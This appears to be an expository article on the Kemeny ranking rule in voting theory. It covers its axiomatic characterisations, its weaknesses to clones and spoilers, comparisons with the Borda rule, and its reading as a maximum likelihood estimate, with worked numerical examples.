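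The footrule distance between two rankings is at least their Kendall tau distance and at most twice that distance. The ranking with the smallest total footrule distance therefore has a total Kendall tau distance of at most twice the minimum. This ranking is quick to find because each candidate's contribution to the total footrule distance depends only on that candidate's place.

Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, list guarantees for simpler methods. Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many duels they win, gives a ranking whose Kemeny score is at most 4 times the minimum. The Borda ranking, which orders candidates by how few votes they have against them across all duels, has a factor of 5. A 2007 algorithm by Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy can get within any chosen percentage of the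 minimum in polynomial time, but it is too slow to be practical.

A factor of 2 is a weak guarantee, because the triangle inequality gives the same guarantee for returning whichever vote is closest to the others. Algorithms come closer to the minimum in experiments. Ali and Meila compared 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 sets of votes, and the Borda ranking was never more than 2.5% above the minimum. On the web searches, methods that repeatedly move one candidate to its best place came within 0.05% of the minimum on average and were 100 to 1,000 times faster than the exact solver.

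That may be good enough for search results, but a ranking with a slightly larger total distance can still have the wrong winner. This is less of a concern when the votes agree strongly, because many simple methods then find the Kemeny ranking itself. Ali and Meila recommend the Borda rule in such cases.

They argue that the exact answer has little meaning when there is no consensus. One additional vote can change it, and very different rankings can tie for the minimum score. If half the voters submit one ranking and half submit its reverse, every possible ranking is a Kemeny ranking. This is a good reason not to spend hours computing an exact ranking of web pages. It is less persuasive for a committee that has adopted the Kemeny rule and has to fill a post, since the committee needs the correct result even when it is close.

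## The axioms behind equal weight for every duel

A voter who ranks *a* first and *b* last affects the duel between them as much as a voter who ranks *a* ninth and *b* tenth. Kemeny derived this equal weight from axioms about the distance between two rankings. Young and Levenglick thought this missed the point, because a group cares about how a rule turns votes into a result, and the distance is only a means to that end. They chose three conditions on the rule itself and proved that only the Kemeny rule meets them all. The equal weight follows from these conditions, although none of them refers to a candidate's position in a vote.

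### Neutrality, consistency and the Condorcet condition

The theorem is about rules that turn any collection of votes into one ranking, or into several when there is a tie.

Neutrality means that the rule treats all candidates alike. If a and b trade places in every vote, they also trade places in the result.

Consistency requires that if two committees vote separately and at least one ranking wins in both, then pooling their votes makes exactly those shared rankings win. The Kemeny rule has this property because a ranking's total distance from the pooled votes is the sum of its total distances from each committee's votes. A ranking with the smallest total in each committee therefore has the smallest total overall, and any ranking that did not win in both has a larger one.

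The Condorcet condition concerns candidates who stand next to each other in a winning ranking. If most voters prefer x to y, no winning ranking may have y immediately above x. If x and y tie in their duel, swapping them must give another winning ranking. The earlier argument about swapping neighbours shows that the Kemeny rule satisfies both requirements.

Zwicker (2004) grants in *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin* that these requirements "may sound a bit peculiar at first". They are stronger than the familiar principle that a Condorcet winner comes first. Lederer (2024) points out in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that people often misquote the theorem by using the weaker principle instead. Zwicker also did this in a 2016 handbook chapter.

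The theorem is false with the weaker principle. One counterexample is the rule that finds the Kemeny rankings and, if several tie, keeps only those that agree best with the candidates' Borda points. This rule is neutral and consistent, and it puts a Condorcet winner first. But for the two votes abc and bca, the Kemeny rule returns abc, bac and bca, while this rule returns only bac. The requirement about ties excludes this rule, because a and b tie in their duel and are neighbours in bac, so abc should win as well.

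### Why only the Kemeny rule is left

The first step of the proof shows that the result can depend only on the margins. Suppose two groups of voters, P and Q, have the same margin in every duel. Let R be a third group, whose votes are those of P reversed. If P and R merge, every duel is tied. Any two neighbours in a winning ranking can then trade places, so every ranking wins. By consistency, a group for which every ranking wins does not change the result when it joins another group.

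If we merge all three, the result must be Q's, because P and R together have no effect. Q and R together also tie in every duel, so the result must be P's as well. P and Q therefore have the same result.

This does not yet exclude the Borda rule, because Borda points can also be worked out from the duels. The Condorcet condition excludes it in the next step, which the familiar nine votes (2 abc, 4 bca and 3 cab) illustrate well. They split into three groups, and the conditions settle the result in each:

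| Votes in the group | Duels | Winning rankings |
|---|---|---|
| abc, bca, cab | a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 2 to 1 | abc, bca, cab |
| abc, bca | b beats c 2 to 0, the others tie | abc, bac, bca |
| bca, bca, cab, cab | c beats a 4 to 0, the others tie | bca, cba, cab |

In the group of three, the majorities rule out any ranking with b immediately above a, c immediately above b, or a immediately above c, which eliminates bac, cba and acb. If one of the other three rankings wins, they all must, because renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three votes.

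In the group of two, a ties with both other candidates and can trade places with either neighbour. If c stood above b, we could move a so that c stood immediately above b, but this isn't allowed because a majority prefers b to c. So b stands above c, and a can stand anywhere. The same reasoning applies to the group of four, where b is the candidate who can stand anywhere.

Only bca wins in all three groups, so by consistency it is the result for the nine voters. This is the Kemeny ranking, found without measuring any distance. The Borda rule violates the Condorcet condition in the group of two, where it returns only bac. It gives b more points than a because b beats c, although a and b tie. Under the condition, b's win over c does not break that tie.

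Young and Levenglick showed that the margins in any election with three candidates can be built in this way from a balanced cycle and groups in which only one duel has a winner. Elections with more candidates need a geometric argument, in which each election is a point in a space with one coordinate for each margin. If a ranking wins at two points, consistency makes it win at every point between them. The elections in which a given ranking wins therefore form a convex region, and a flat boundary separates the regions of two different rankings.

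On such a boundary, some weighted sum of the margins equals zero. The results for two and three candidates determine the weights. Pairs that both rankings put in the same order get weight zero, and all the pairs on which they differ get the same weight. So the boundary lies where the margins that each ranking contradicts add up to the same total, as under the Kemeny rule.

Young and Levenglick also replaced the majority principle with a much weaker condition, which only requires that a candidate who ties every duel can stand anywhere in a winning ranking. Together with neutrality and consistency, this condition leaves just three rules: the Kemeny rule, the rule that reverses the Kemeny rule's rankings, and the rule under which every ranking always wins. The majority principle is then needed only to choose the Kemeny rule from these three, since the other two oppose or ignore the majority.

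### Consistency fails if only a winner is chosen

A group filling one post might want consistency for winners instead of rankings. If two committees would each elect only b, then together they should also elect b. Young and Levenglick proved that no rule can guarantee this and also respect Condorcet's principle, which here means that if any candidates lose no duel, the rule elects exactly those candidates.

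Their proof starts with any election in which every candidate loses a duel, such as the nine votes. Suppose the rule elects b there, as the Kemeny rule does. Since a beats b by 5 to 4, we can add a second group in which b beats a by the same margin and everyone puts c last. Ten voters submit bac and nine submit abc:

| Duel | Nine voters | Nineteen voters | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 5 to 4 | 9 to 10 | 14 to 14 |
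| a against c | 2 to 7 | 19 to 0 | 21 to 7 |
| b against c | 6 to 3 | 19 to 0 | 25 to 3 |

The nineteen voters elect b, their Condorcet winner. Both groups have chosen b, so consistency requires b to be the only winner when they merge. But among all 28 voters, neither a nor b loses a duel, so Condorcet's principle requires electing both. If the rule had elected a or c from the nine votes instead, the same construction would work with the candidate who beats that winner.

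Adding another nine voters with the same votes as the first nine makes the conflict worse. Each of the three groups elects b, but together the 37 voters prefer a to b by 19 to 18 and a to c by 23 to 14, so a is the Condorcet winner.

None of this contradicts the theorem about rankings. The nine voters rank the candidates bca and the nineteen rank them bac. The two groups agree on the winner but not on the whole ranking, so consistency for rankings does not apply when they merge.

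Young had earlier proved that a rule for choosing only winners, if it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, is consistent exactly when it gives points by place, possibly with further sets of points to break ties. Young and Levenglick found it hard to see how a ranking rule without consistency could win general acceptance. Their argument is persuasive for groups that need a full ranking, but less so for a committee that is only electing a chair, because its members could see b win in every subgroup and lose in the full vote.

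### Weights that depend on position

Lederer placed the Kemeny rule and the positional scoring rules in one family, the bivariate scoring rules, which makes it possible to ask directly what equal weight achieves. For each pair of candidates, a voter who ranks them in places i and j, where i is the higher place, gives s(i,j) points to that order. A possible consensus ranking gains these points if it keeps the voter's order and loses them if it reverses it. The ranking with the highest total wins. The weights s(i,j) cannot be negative, and at least one must be positive.

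If s(i,j) is always 1, this is the Kemeny rule. If s(i,j) = j − i, it is the Borda rule, because the total weight for a over b is then a's Borda points minus b's. Any other positional scoring rule fits in the same way if the weight is the difference between the points for the two places.

Lederer illustrates the difference with seven voters and four candidates, a, b, c and d. Only a, b and c have to be ranked, for example because d withdrew after the vote.

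| Number of voters | Vote |
|---|---|
| 3 | abcd |
| 2 | bcda |
| 2 | cdab |

These are the net points for each pair under the two rules:

| Order | Votes for and against | Kemeny weights | Borda weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above b | 5 to 2 | +3 | −1 |
| b above c | 5 to 2 | +3 | −1 |
| c above a | 4 to 3 | +1 | +2 |

The three majorities form a cycle, and the Kemeny rule overrides the weakest, c over a, which gives abc. Under the Borda rule, the two voters with bcda each give b 3 more points than a, because they put b first and a last. The five voters who prefer a to b each give a only 1 more point than b, so they are outweighed by 6 points to 5. In the same way, two other voters outweigh the five who prefer b to c. The Borda totals are 13 for c, 12 for b and 11 for a, so the result is cba, the reverse of the Kemeny ranking.

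Candidate d causes this reversal, even though it came last of the four in the original Borda count, with 6 points. If we delete d from the votes and count again, the Borda scores are 8 for a, 7 for b and 6 for c, which gives the Kemeny order. The Kemeny order of a, b and c is the same with or without d, because deleting d does not change their three duels.

Lederer proved that the Kemeny rule is the only bivariate scoring rule with this kind of independence, in which the ranking of a set of candidates depends only on how the voters order the members of that set. The proof needs just two voters. One puts a in place i and b in place j, and the other puts b in place i and a in place j. By symmetry, a and b tie. The first voter then moves the other candidates so that a lands in another place k and b in a lower place l. This voter still prefers a to b, so if the other candidates are irrelevant,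 a and b must still tie, which requires s(k,l) = s(i,j). The same reasoning applies to any two pairs of places, so all the weights are equal.

For example, if one voter ranks the candidates abcd and another ranks them bacd, the Borda rule ties a and b. If the first voter changes abcd to acdb, the Borda rule puts a ahead of b by 5 points to 3, although neither voter has changed their mind about a and b.

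Independence from outside candidates would not by itself rule out a Borda count, since we could delete the outsiders and recount. Lederer's uniqueness result also needs a condition that ties the ranking of a large set to the rankings of its parts. In the seven-vote example, the Borda rule ranks all four candidates cbad, but a recount among just a, b and c, which are adjacent in that ranking, gives abc. The recounted Borda rule therefore contradicts its own ranking of a block of adjacent candidates, which no bivariate scoring rule does.

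Lederer showed that the bivariate scoring rules are the only rules that satisfy this block condition, neutrality, consistency, equal treatment of voters and two mild requirements. The first is that enough copies of one group's votes can outweigh any other group. The second is, roughly, that when there is only one voter, the ranking of two candidates follows that voter's preference.

### Arrow's condition and its local form

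Kenneth Arrow's independence condition is much stricter. It requires the order of any two candidates in the result to depend only on how voters order those two. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule can satisfy this condition if it also produces a ranking for every possible collection of votes, respects unanimous preferences and does not let a single voter dictate the result.

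The Kemeny rule fails the condition. With two votes for abc, four for bca and three for cab, it gives the ranking bca, with b above a. If every voter puts c last, there are five votes for abc and four for bac. The result is then abc, with a above b, although no voter has changed their order of a and b.

So the Kemeny rule ignores candidates outside the set to be ranked, but the order of two candidates within the set can depend on the others. Lederer does not regard this as a flaw specific to the Kemeny rule. When the majorities among three candidates form a cycle, any rule that follows the majority when ranking only two of them must reverse at least one of those pairwise orders when it ranks all three.

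Much of the appeal of Arrow's condition is that it rules out spoilers. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) gives an example inspired by the 2016 US Republican primaries. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25% rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35% rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

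Preventing this does not require the full condition. Maskin describes a spoiler as someone who changes the order of two rivals by moving from the bottom of every vote to the top of some. Under the Kemeny rule, such a candidate cannot change the others' order. A candidate who is first or last on every vote gets the same score in every duel, and so beats all the others, loses to all of them or ties with all of them. None of these results can create a cycle that would change how the others are ranked.

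The Kemeny rule also satisfies a local form of Arrow's condition. The order of any block of consecutive candidates in a Kemeny ranking is also a Kemeny ranking of that block alone. Otherwise we could reorder the block to get a smaller total without changing any other pair, and the original total would not have been the smallest. If the whole Kemeny ranking is unique, so is the ranking of the block.

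This is useful to a committee that has ranked job applicants. If the first choice declines or the last applicant drops out, the others stay in the same order and the committee does not need to recount. But if an applicant in the middle withdraws, the order of the others can change. For example, if c withdraws from the ranking bca, the new ranking is ab, because a beats b by 5 to 4.

The Borda rule can avoid such reversals if the committee keeps the original points, but then a withdrawn candidate continues to affect the result:

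| Property | Kemeny | Borda, original points | Borda, recounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside candidates cannot affect the ranking of a set | Yes | No | Yes |
| A block keeps its order when ranked alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any smaller set keeps its order when ranked alone | No | Yes | No |

No reasonable rule has all three properties. Lederer notes that, by Arrow's theorem, a rule that respects unanimous preferences can have both the first and the third only if a single voter decides everything.

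### Strength of preference

Maskin objects that Arrow's condition excludes information that a good rule should use. Suppose 45 of 100 voters submit xzy and 55 submit yxz. The Borda rule gives x 145 points, y 110 and z 45. If the 45 voters submit xyz instead, x still has 145 points but y has 155 and wins, although no voter has changed their order of x and y. Arrow's condition forbids this switch, but Maskin thinks it is justified, because the 45 voters probably prefer x to y more strongly when they rank z between them. The Kemeny rule puts y first in both cases, since 55 voters prefer y to x and y also beats z.

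The inference from position to strength of preference can be proved. Suppose a voter has three levels of satisfaction, high, middle and low, and an observer who knows nothing about the candidates considers every way of matching these levels to x, y and z equally likely, whatever the levels are. If the voter ranks z between x and y, the gap in satisfaction between x and y is high minus low. If z is above both, the gap is only middle minus low, and if z is below both, it is only high minus middle. The gap is therefore larger on average when z is in between. If the satisfaction levels are independent and spread evenly over a fixed range, the expected gap is proportional to the difference between the two candidates' positions, which is how the Borda rule weights them.

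Maskin sees no way to check what voters say about how strongly they feel. Asking them directly would be simpler, but they would have a reason to exaggerate even with only two candidates. Their rankings are therefore the best available evidence of how strongly they feel.

Maskin accordingly proposes relaxing Arrow's condition so that the order of x and y in the result may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many candidates that voter puts between them. Only the Borda rule satisfies this relaxed condition together with several others that almost all common rules satisfy.

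The Kemeny rule fails even the relaxed condition. If the three voters with cab in the nine-vote example move c to the bottom, there are five votes for abc and four for bca. Candidate c is not between a and b on those three votes before or after the change, yet the Kemeny ranking changes from bca to abc, which reverses the order of a and b. Under the Borda rule, b stays three points ahead of a. This result is awkward for anyone who defends the Kemeny rule by saying that third candidates should be irrelevant. The better defence is that a ranking has to fit together as a whole, and that c's duels with a and b are evidence about where all three belong. The statistical justification makes this idea precise.

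The claim about strength is also open to a good objection, since the number of places between two candidates measures strength of preference only relative to who else is on the ballot. A voter who thinks a excellent and b dreadful may put a directly above b, while a voter who puts five candidates between them may think all seven much the same. In Lederer's example, the voters who rank the candidates bcda have two candidates between b and a. If d never ran, they would have only one, although they would feel the same about a and b.

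Maskin's observer can ignore this because, to the observer, the candidates are interchangeable. Maskin defends this assumption by pointing out that a group usually chooses its voting rule before it knows what it will be voting on. But people nominate candidates after the rule is in place, when they know a lot about the candidates. Someone who expects most of b's opponents to rank a new candidate between a and b can widen the apparent gap between a and b by nominating that candidate. The assumption that candidates are interchangeable then no longer fits the election.

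Whether all duels deserve equal weight depends on how the list of candidates was chosen. If the list is fixed and nobody chose it with the result in mind, a candidate's position in a ranking may well be evidence of strength, which the Kemeny rule ignores. The case for equal weight is stronger when the list is somewhat arbitrary or open to manipulation. Even then, equal weight removes only the effect of position, and extra candidates can still affect the result through their own duels.

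### Six copies of one candidate

Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, explain that it is reasonable to call candidates clones when no voter ranks an outsider between them, because such votes are consistent with the candidates being very close in all the qualities voters care about.

Take the nine votes again and replace b with six clones, b1 to b6, in the same order in every vote. Each clone has the same duels with a and c as b had before. So a beats each clone by a margin of 1, each clone beats c by 3, and c still beats a by 5:

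| Ranking | Majorities overruled | Cost with one b | Cost with six |
|---|---|---|---|
| b's, c, a | a over each b | 1 | 6 |
| c, a, b's | each b over c | 3 | 18 |
| a, b's, c | c over a | 5 | 5 |

With one b, the Kemeny ranking is b, c, a. With six, it is a, b1, b2, b3, b4, b5, b6, c. Candidate a rises from last place to first and c drops from second place to last, although no voter has changed their mind about a, c or the b's.

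Splitting up the clones does not give a lower total. If c stands above a, each clone adds least when placed above both, where it adds 1, so the total is at least 6. If a stands above c, the majority for c over a makes the total at least 5, and putting all the clones between a and c adds nothing. With up to four clones, the b's still come first. With five there is a tie, and with six or more a wins.

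This happens because each clone adds its own duels, each with full weight. The rule now counts the five voters' preference for a over b six times, but the seven voters' preference for c over a only once. Giving every duel equal weight therefore gives an opinion more weight when it is counted in several duels.

Here the clones harm their own side, but clones can also change which of two other candidates wins. Suppose there is again only one b, and four clones replace a. The ranking with b first, then c, then the a's overrules four majorities of margin 1, for a total of 4. The ranking with c first, then the a's, then b overrules only the majority for b over c, which has margin 3. Cloning a, who came last in the original ranking, therefore changes the winner from b to c. The three voters with cab would have good reason to nominate the clones.

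Clones also affect the Borda rule. With six b's, b1 gets 55 points, a gets 32 and c gets 25, whereas the original b was only tied with c. Adding clones helps b1 because the lower b's widen the gap between b1 and the candidates below them. A party could therefore gain by nominating more people under the Borda rule but lose by doing so under the Kemeny rule.

In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman introduced a condition that excludes such effects. It requires that removing one of several clones not change whether any of the clones wins, or whether any particular outsider wins. Tideman knew the problem from experience, having won a school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tells this story and notes that the Kemeny rule fails Tideman's condition.

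They also list rules that pass it and, like the Kemeny rule, use only the margins of duels. Ranked pairs passes if ties are broken in a suitable way. In the example with six b's, it first accepts the order of the clones among themselves, where all nine voters agree. It then accepts c over a, with a margin of 5, and each b over c, with a margin of 3. The majorities for a over the b's come last, and ranked pairs skips them because they would complete a cycle. So b1 wins, however many clones there are.

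The Schulze method, which rates each chain of duels by its weakest link, also passes. The chain from any b through c to a has a weakest link of 3, which is stronger than a's direct win of 1, and further clones do not change either number. Since this method also relies on duels, the trouble with the Kemeny rule is that it adds up their margins, which lets many copies of a small majority outweigh a large one.

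Berker and colleagues consider exact clones unlikely in political elections with few candidates, but such clones are easy to create when the candidates are drafts of a text, web pages or versions of an AI model. Near-clones are more common and can have the same effect, since every additional candidate adds duels even if some voters don't rank the similar ones next to each other.

One possible repair is to treat each group of clones as a single candidate, choose the winning group and then choose a winner within it. Berker and colleagues give an algorithm that does this for any rule that chooses winners and treats all candidates alike. Applied to the example with six b's, it first recovers the original election, which the b's win, and then elects b1. The repaired rule still elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, but the repair works only on exact clones. If different voters put c between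 different pairs of b's, there may be no clones left to combine, in which case the algorithm changes nothing.

Young and Levenglick proved that the Kemeny rule is the only neutral and consistent ranking rule that satisfies their Condorcet condition. Since the Kemeny rule is vulnerable to clones, any neutral ranking rule that resists clones must violate either consistency or the Condorcet condition.

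## The Kemeny ranking as a statistical estimate

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) contrasts two views of voting. In the first, which underlies the axioms, votes are preferences that a fair rule ought to respect, and the rule is a way to find a compromise between voters who want different things. In the second, which was Condorcet's, some candidates really are better than others, and each vote is a noisy estimate of how good they are. The second view suits a panel ranking grant applications better than an election between parties with opposed interests. Where it applies, there is a correct ranking, and we can ask which ranking the votes make most likely.

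### The likelihood of a ranking

Condorcet's model, as Young reconstructed it, assumes that a true ranking exists and that each voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that all these judgements are independent.

Take the nine votes (2 abc, 4 bca and 3 cab) and let p be 0.6. Each voter makes three comparisons, for a total of 27. The ranking bca has a total distance of 10 from the votes, so if it is the true ranking, the voters got 10 comparisons wrong and 17 right. The probability of these exact votes is then 0.6¹⁷ × 0.4¹⁰. If the true ranking is cab, which has a total distance of 12, the probability is 0.6¹⁵ × 0.4¹², which is 4/9 as large.

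In general, let T be the number of comparisons in all the votes together and D the total distance of a ranking from them. If that ranking is the true one, then

probability of the votes = p^(T−D) × (1−p)^D = p^T × ((1−p)/p)^D.

Statisticians call this the likelihood of the ranking. T is the same for every ranking, and (1−p)/p is less than 1, so each additional disagreement lowers the likelihood by the same factor. The Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance, so it has the highest likelihood whatever the value of p and is the maximum likelihood estimate of the true ranking.

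If all six rankings were equally plausible before the vote, Bayes' rule turns the likelihoods into probabilities. For p = 0.6 they are:

| Ranking | Total distance | Probability that it is the true ranking |
|---|---|---|
| bca | 10 | 47.0% |
| cab | 12 | 20.9% |
| cba | 13 | 13.9% |
| abc | 14 | 9.3% |
| bac | 15 | 6.2% |
| acb | 17 | 2.7% |

The Kemeny ranking is the best guess here but is still more likely to be wrong than right. As the number of voters grows, the probability that it is the true ranking approaches 100%.

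The table also shows why c's duels matter for the order of a and b. The voters prefer a to b by 5 to 4, and that duel alone would make it 60% likely that a is better. But c beats a by 7 to 2 and loses to b by 6 to 3, which suggests that a is worse than c and b is better. With these duels included, the three rankings with a above b have a combined probability of only 33%. A rule that satisfies Arrow's independence condition could not use c's duels to order a and b.

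### Votes without cycles

A voter who judges each pair independently can produce a cycle, such as a above b, b above c and c above a. With three candidates and p = 0.6, this happens 24% of the time. Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin objected in 2000 that the Kemeny rule therefore treats some groups of votes as if they came from nonexistent voters with cyclic preferences.

One answer is to discard any cyclic vote and let the voter start again until a ranking emerges. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, point out that this gives the Mallows model described earlier, with θ = (1−p)/p. For p = 0.6, each additional pair that a vote orders wrongly multiplies its probability by 2/3. If the true ranking is abc, the votes then have these probabilities:

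| Vote | Distance from abc | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 28.4% |
| acb | 1 | 18.9% |
| bac | 1 | 18.9% |
| bca | 2 | 12.6% |
| cab | 2 | 12.6% |
| cba | 3 | 8.4% |

Discarding cycles multiplies the probability of every remaining vote by the same number, and that number is the same whichever ranking is true. The Kemeny ranking is still the most likely one, so Saari and Merlin's objection does not affect the estimate.

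However, p now applies only to neighbours in the true ranking. Voters still order each pair of neighbours correctly 60% of the time, but they order a and c correctly 66% of the time. With ten candidates, they order the first and the last correctly 94% of the time. So in the Mallows model, a voter is less likely to confuse the best candidate with the worst than with the second best.

The Kemeny rule gives all these comparisons equal weight, even though some are more accurate than others, because the extra accuracy comes from the other comparisons. Someone who correctly puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. The rule already counts the first two judgements, so giving the third more weight would count the same evidence twice.

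### Unequal reliability

Some judgements may be more reliable than others. If a voter who is right with probability p prefers x to y, this multiplies the odds that x is better by p/(1−p). When judgements are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Each judgement should therefore be weighted by its log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).

Giving all judgements equal weight is correct only if they are equally reliable. A judgement that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, and one that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Each judgement's weight should be proportional to the logarithm of its factor, so the first should count about 5.4 times as much as the second. One expert at 90% should therefore outweigh five voters at 60%, whose combined factor is 7.6, but not six, whose combined factor is 11.4. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush derived this weighting in 1982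 for voters who differ in competence.

*Objective Social Choice*, a paper on combining noisy votes, states that the usual assumption of identically distributed errors is often unrealistic.

If voters' noise differs, outside information about each voter can be used to derive a rule that selects the most likely ranking. Without such information, a committee has little basis for weighting voters unequally. Voters may also be less reliable on some pairs than others, for instance if they rank their bottom candidates carelessly.

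The assumption that errors are independent can also fail. If three reviewers copy a fourth, the model counts one judgement as four. Clones cause the same problem within a single vote. Someone who underrates b1 relative to a will probably also underrate five near-copies of b1, but the model treats these as six separate mistakes. This is a statistical reason to distrust the Kemeny ranking when the list contains many similar candidates.

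### Errors that depend on distance

Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004), in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, let the probability of a correct judgement rise with the number of places between two candidates in the true ranking. Since nobody knows the true ranking, they give a comparison between two candidates more weight when the ranking being tested puts them further apart.

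Their example has nine voters and four candidates:

| Duel | Votes |
|---|---|
| a against b | 5 to 4 |
| a against c | 5 to 4 |
| a against d | 5 to 4 |
| b against c | 5 to 4 |
| b against d | 7 to 2 |
| c against d | 6 to 3 |

The Kemeny ranking is abcd, which agrees with every majority. But suppose voters order adjacent candidates correctly only 51% of the time, candidates two places apart 71% of the time and candidates three places apart 80% of the time. The log-odds weights are then 0.04, 0.92 and 1.38.

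Changing abcd to bacd loses one agreement on a and b, which lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.04. It also puts b three places above d and a two places above d, so the seven votes for b over d get the larger weight and the five votes for a over d get the smaller one. This raises the log-likelihood by 2 × (1.38 − 0.92), or about 0.92, so bacd is the more likely ranking even though a is the Condorcet winner. In this family of error models, abcd becomes the most likely ranking again once voters judge neighbours correctly more than about 70.5% of the time.

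Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, found that this model leads exactly to the Borda rule when the log-odds of a voter ordering two alternatives correctly are proportional to how many places apart they are. For example, if voters are right about neighbours 60% of the time, they must be right 69% of the time about alternatives two places apart and 77% of the time about those three places apart.

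Suppose x is immediately above y and we swap them. Every other candidate is then one place closer to one of them and one place farther from the other. The effects of these changes add up to the difference between the Borda scores of x and y, so the swap improves the ranking exactly when y has more Borda points. The dispute between Borda and Condorcet is therefore partly a factual question about how quickly errors become rarer as candidates get farther apart.

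The Kemeny rule has an advantage when there are many voters and their error rates are unknown. If voters judge every pair correctly more than half the time, the majority in a large enough electorate will almost certainly be right about every pair. The majorities then contain no cycles, and the Kemeny ranking is the true one, even if voters' accuracy varies widely between pairs.

The Borda rule has no such guarantee. Suppose the true ranking is abc, where a is a newcomer whom voters find hard to judge. If 51% of votes are abc, 48% are bca and 1% are cba, then 51% of voters correctly rank a above both b and c, and 99% correctly rank b above c. Each majority is correct, so the Kemeny ranking is abc. But b averages 1.48 Borda points per vote while a averages only 1.02, so the Borda rule puts b first however many people vote.

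### The candidate most likely to be best

A committee filling one post wants to know who is best, not which ranking is most likely. *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014) separates these questions by distinguishing the unknown truth from the decision to be made. Young showed that the answers can differ, using an example from Condorcet in which 60 voters prefer a to b by 31 to 29, a to c by 31 to 29, and b to c by 37 to 23.

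Candidate a is the Condorcet winner, and abc is the Kemeny ranking. If p is 0.55 and all rankings were equally plausible beforehand, the probabilities are:

| Ranking | Agreements with the votes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 99 | 44.5% |
| bac | 97 | 29.8% |
| bca | 95 | 20.0% |
| acb | 85 | 2.7% |
| cab | 83 | 1.8% |
| cba | 81 | 1.2% |

The two rankings with b on top have a combined probability of 49.8%, compared with 47.2% for the two with a on top. So b is more likely to be the best candidate, although the most likely ranking starts with a. The Borda rule also chooses b, by 66 points to 62.

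Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon calculate that b is ahead whenever p is below about 0.556. The votes agree with the Kemeny ranking on 99 of 180 comparisons, or 55%, which suggests that p is in that range.

The Borda rule does well near one half because no single ranking is then much more likely than the others. A candidate's chance of being the best therefore depends roughly on the average number of agreements with the votes over all the rankings that put it first. The candidate's own duels contribute its full Borda score to this average, and every other duel contributes half its votes, so the candidate with the highest Borda score has the highest average.

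The more voters there are, the closer p must be to one half for b to be more likely to be best. With ten times as many voters in the same proportions, p would have to be below about 0.506. The case for Borda is therefore strongest when a small group makes very unreliable judgements.

At the other extreme, Young concluded that when p is close to 1, the best candidate is probably the one whose worst duel result is better than anyone else's. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, think this analysis is flawed. Young's calculation treats whether a is better than b and whether a is better than c as independent, which fits a model where the true comparisons can form a cycle. Procaccia and colleagues showed that if the truth must be a ranking, the candidate most likely to be best at very low noise is always a Kemeny winner. They also confirmed that at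 very high noise it is always a Borda winner.

### Other rules as estimates

Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common rules are maximum likelihood estimates under some error model. They required the votes to be independent given the truth and all voters to have the same error probabilities. Without independence, every rule would qualify, because one can design an error model that gives probability zero to all collections of votes on which the rule would be wrong.

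Every positional scoring rule passes their test, both for choosing a winner and for producing a ranking. To choose a winner, let the probability of a vote be proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points the vote gives the truly best candidate. Multiplying these probabilities adds the points in the exponent, so the candidate with the most points is the most likely to be best.

In the model for the Borda rule with three candidates, a voter puts the best candidate first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. For plurality, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A voter in the plurality model who fails to recognise the best candidate is therefore as likely to put it last as second, which is implausible for anyone who knows something about the candidates. Such models make a rule's assumptions easier to see.

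Some other rules cannot be maximum likelihood estimates because they violate consistency. If an outcome is the most likely one for each of two groups of voters, it must also be the most likely one for both together, since the likelihoods multiply. Conitzer and Sandholm use this to show that no error model of the required kind yields ranked pairs or Copeland's rule.

The same argument applies to the Kemeny rule when voters use it only to choose a winner. In the earlier example with 37 voters, each of three groups elected b, but the three groups together elected a. So no model in which votes are independent given the best candidate makes the Kemeny winner the maximum likelihood estimate of the best candidate. The statistical case for the rule applies only when it is used to estimate the whole ranking.

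Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko show in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* that Litvak's rule, like the Kemeny rule, gives a median ranking that is also a maximum likelihood estimate. Litvak's rule chooses the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the votes, the measure that Dwork and colleagues used to approximate the Kemeny ranking. In the corresponding error model, a vote is less likely the more places its candidates have moved from their true positions. The choice between the two rules then depends on whether voters' mistakes look more like reversed pairs or displaced candidates.

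### Do people make errors like these?

Mallows's model predicts that voters misorder every pair of neighbours in the true ranking equally often, whether the two candidates are almost equal or far apart in quality. Researchers can test this when they know the true ranking. Finding that people rarely confuse the best candidate with the worst would not count against the model, because the model predicts that too.

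Tasks with objective answers make such tests possible. Researchers have asked people to rank pictures by the number of dots in them and sliding-tile puzzles by how far they are from being solved. One alternative model assumes that each item has a quality that people perceive with normally distributed error, so they confuse items of similar quality more often. This model has explained the variation in these rankings better than other models. That counts against the assumption that all comparisons are equally reliable, since neighbours in a ranking can differ slightly or greatly in quality.

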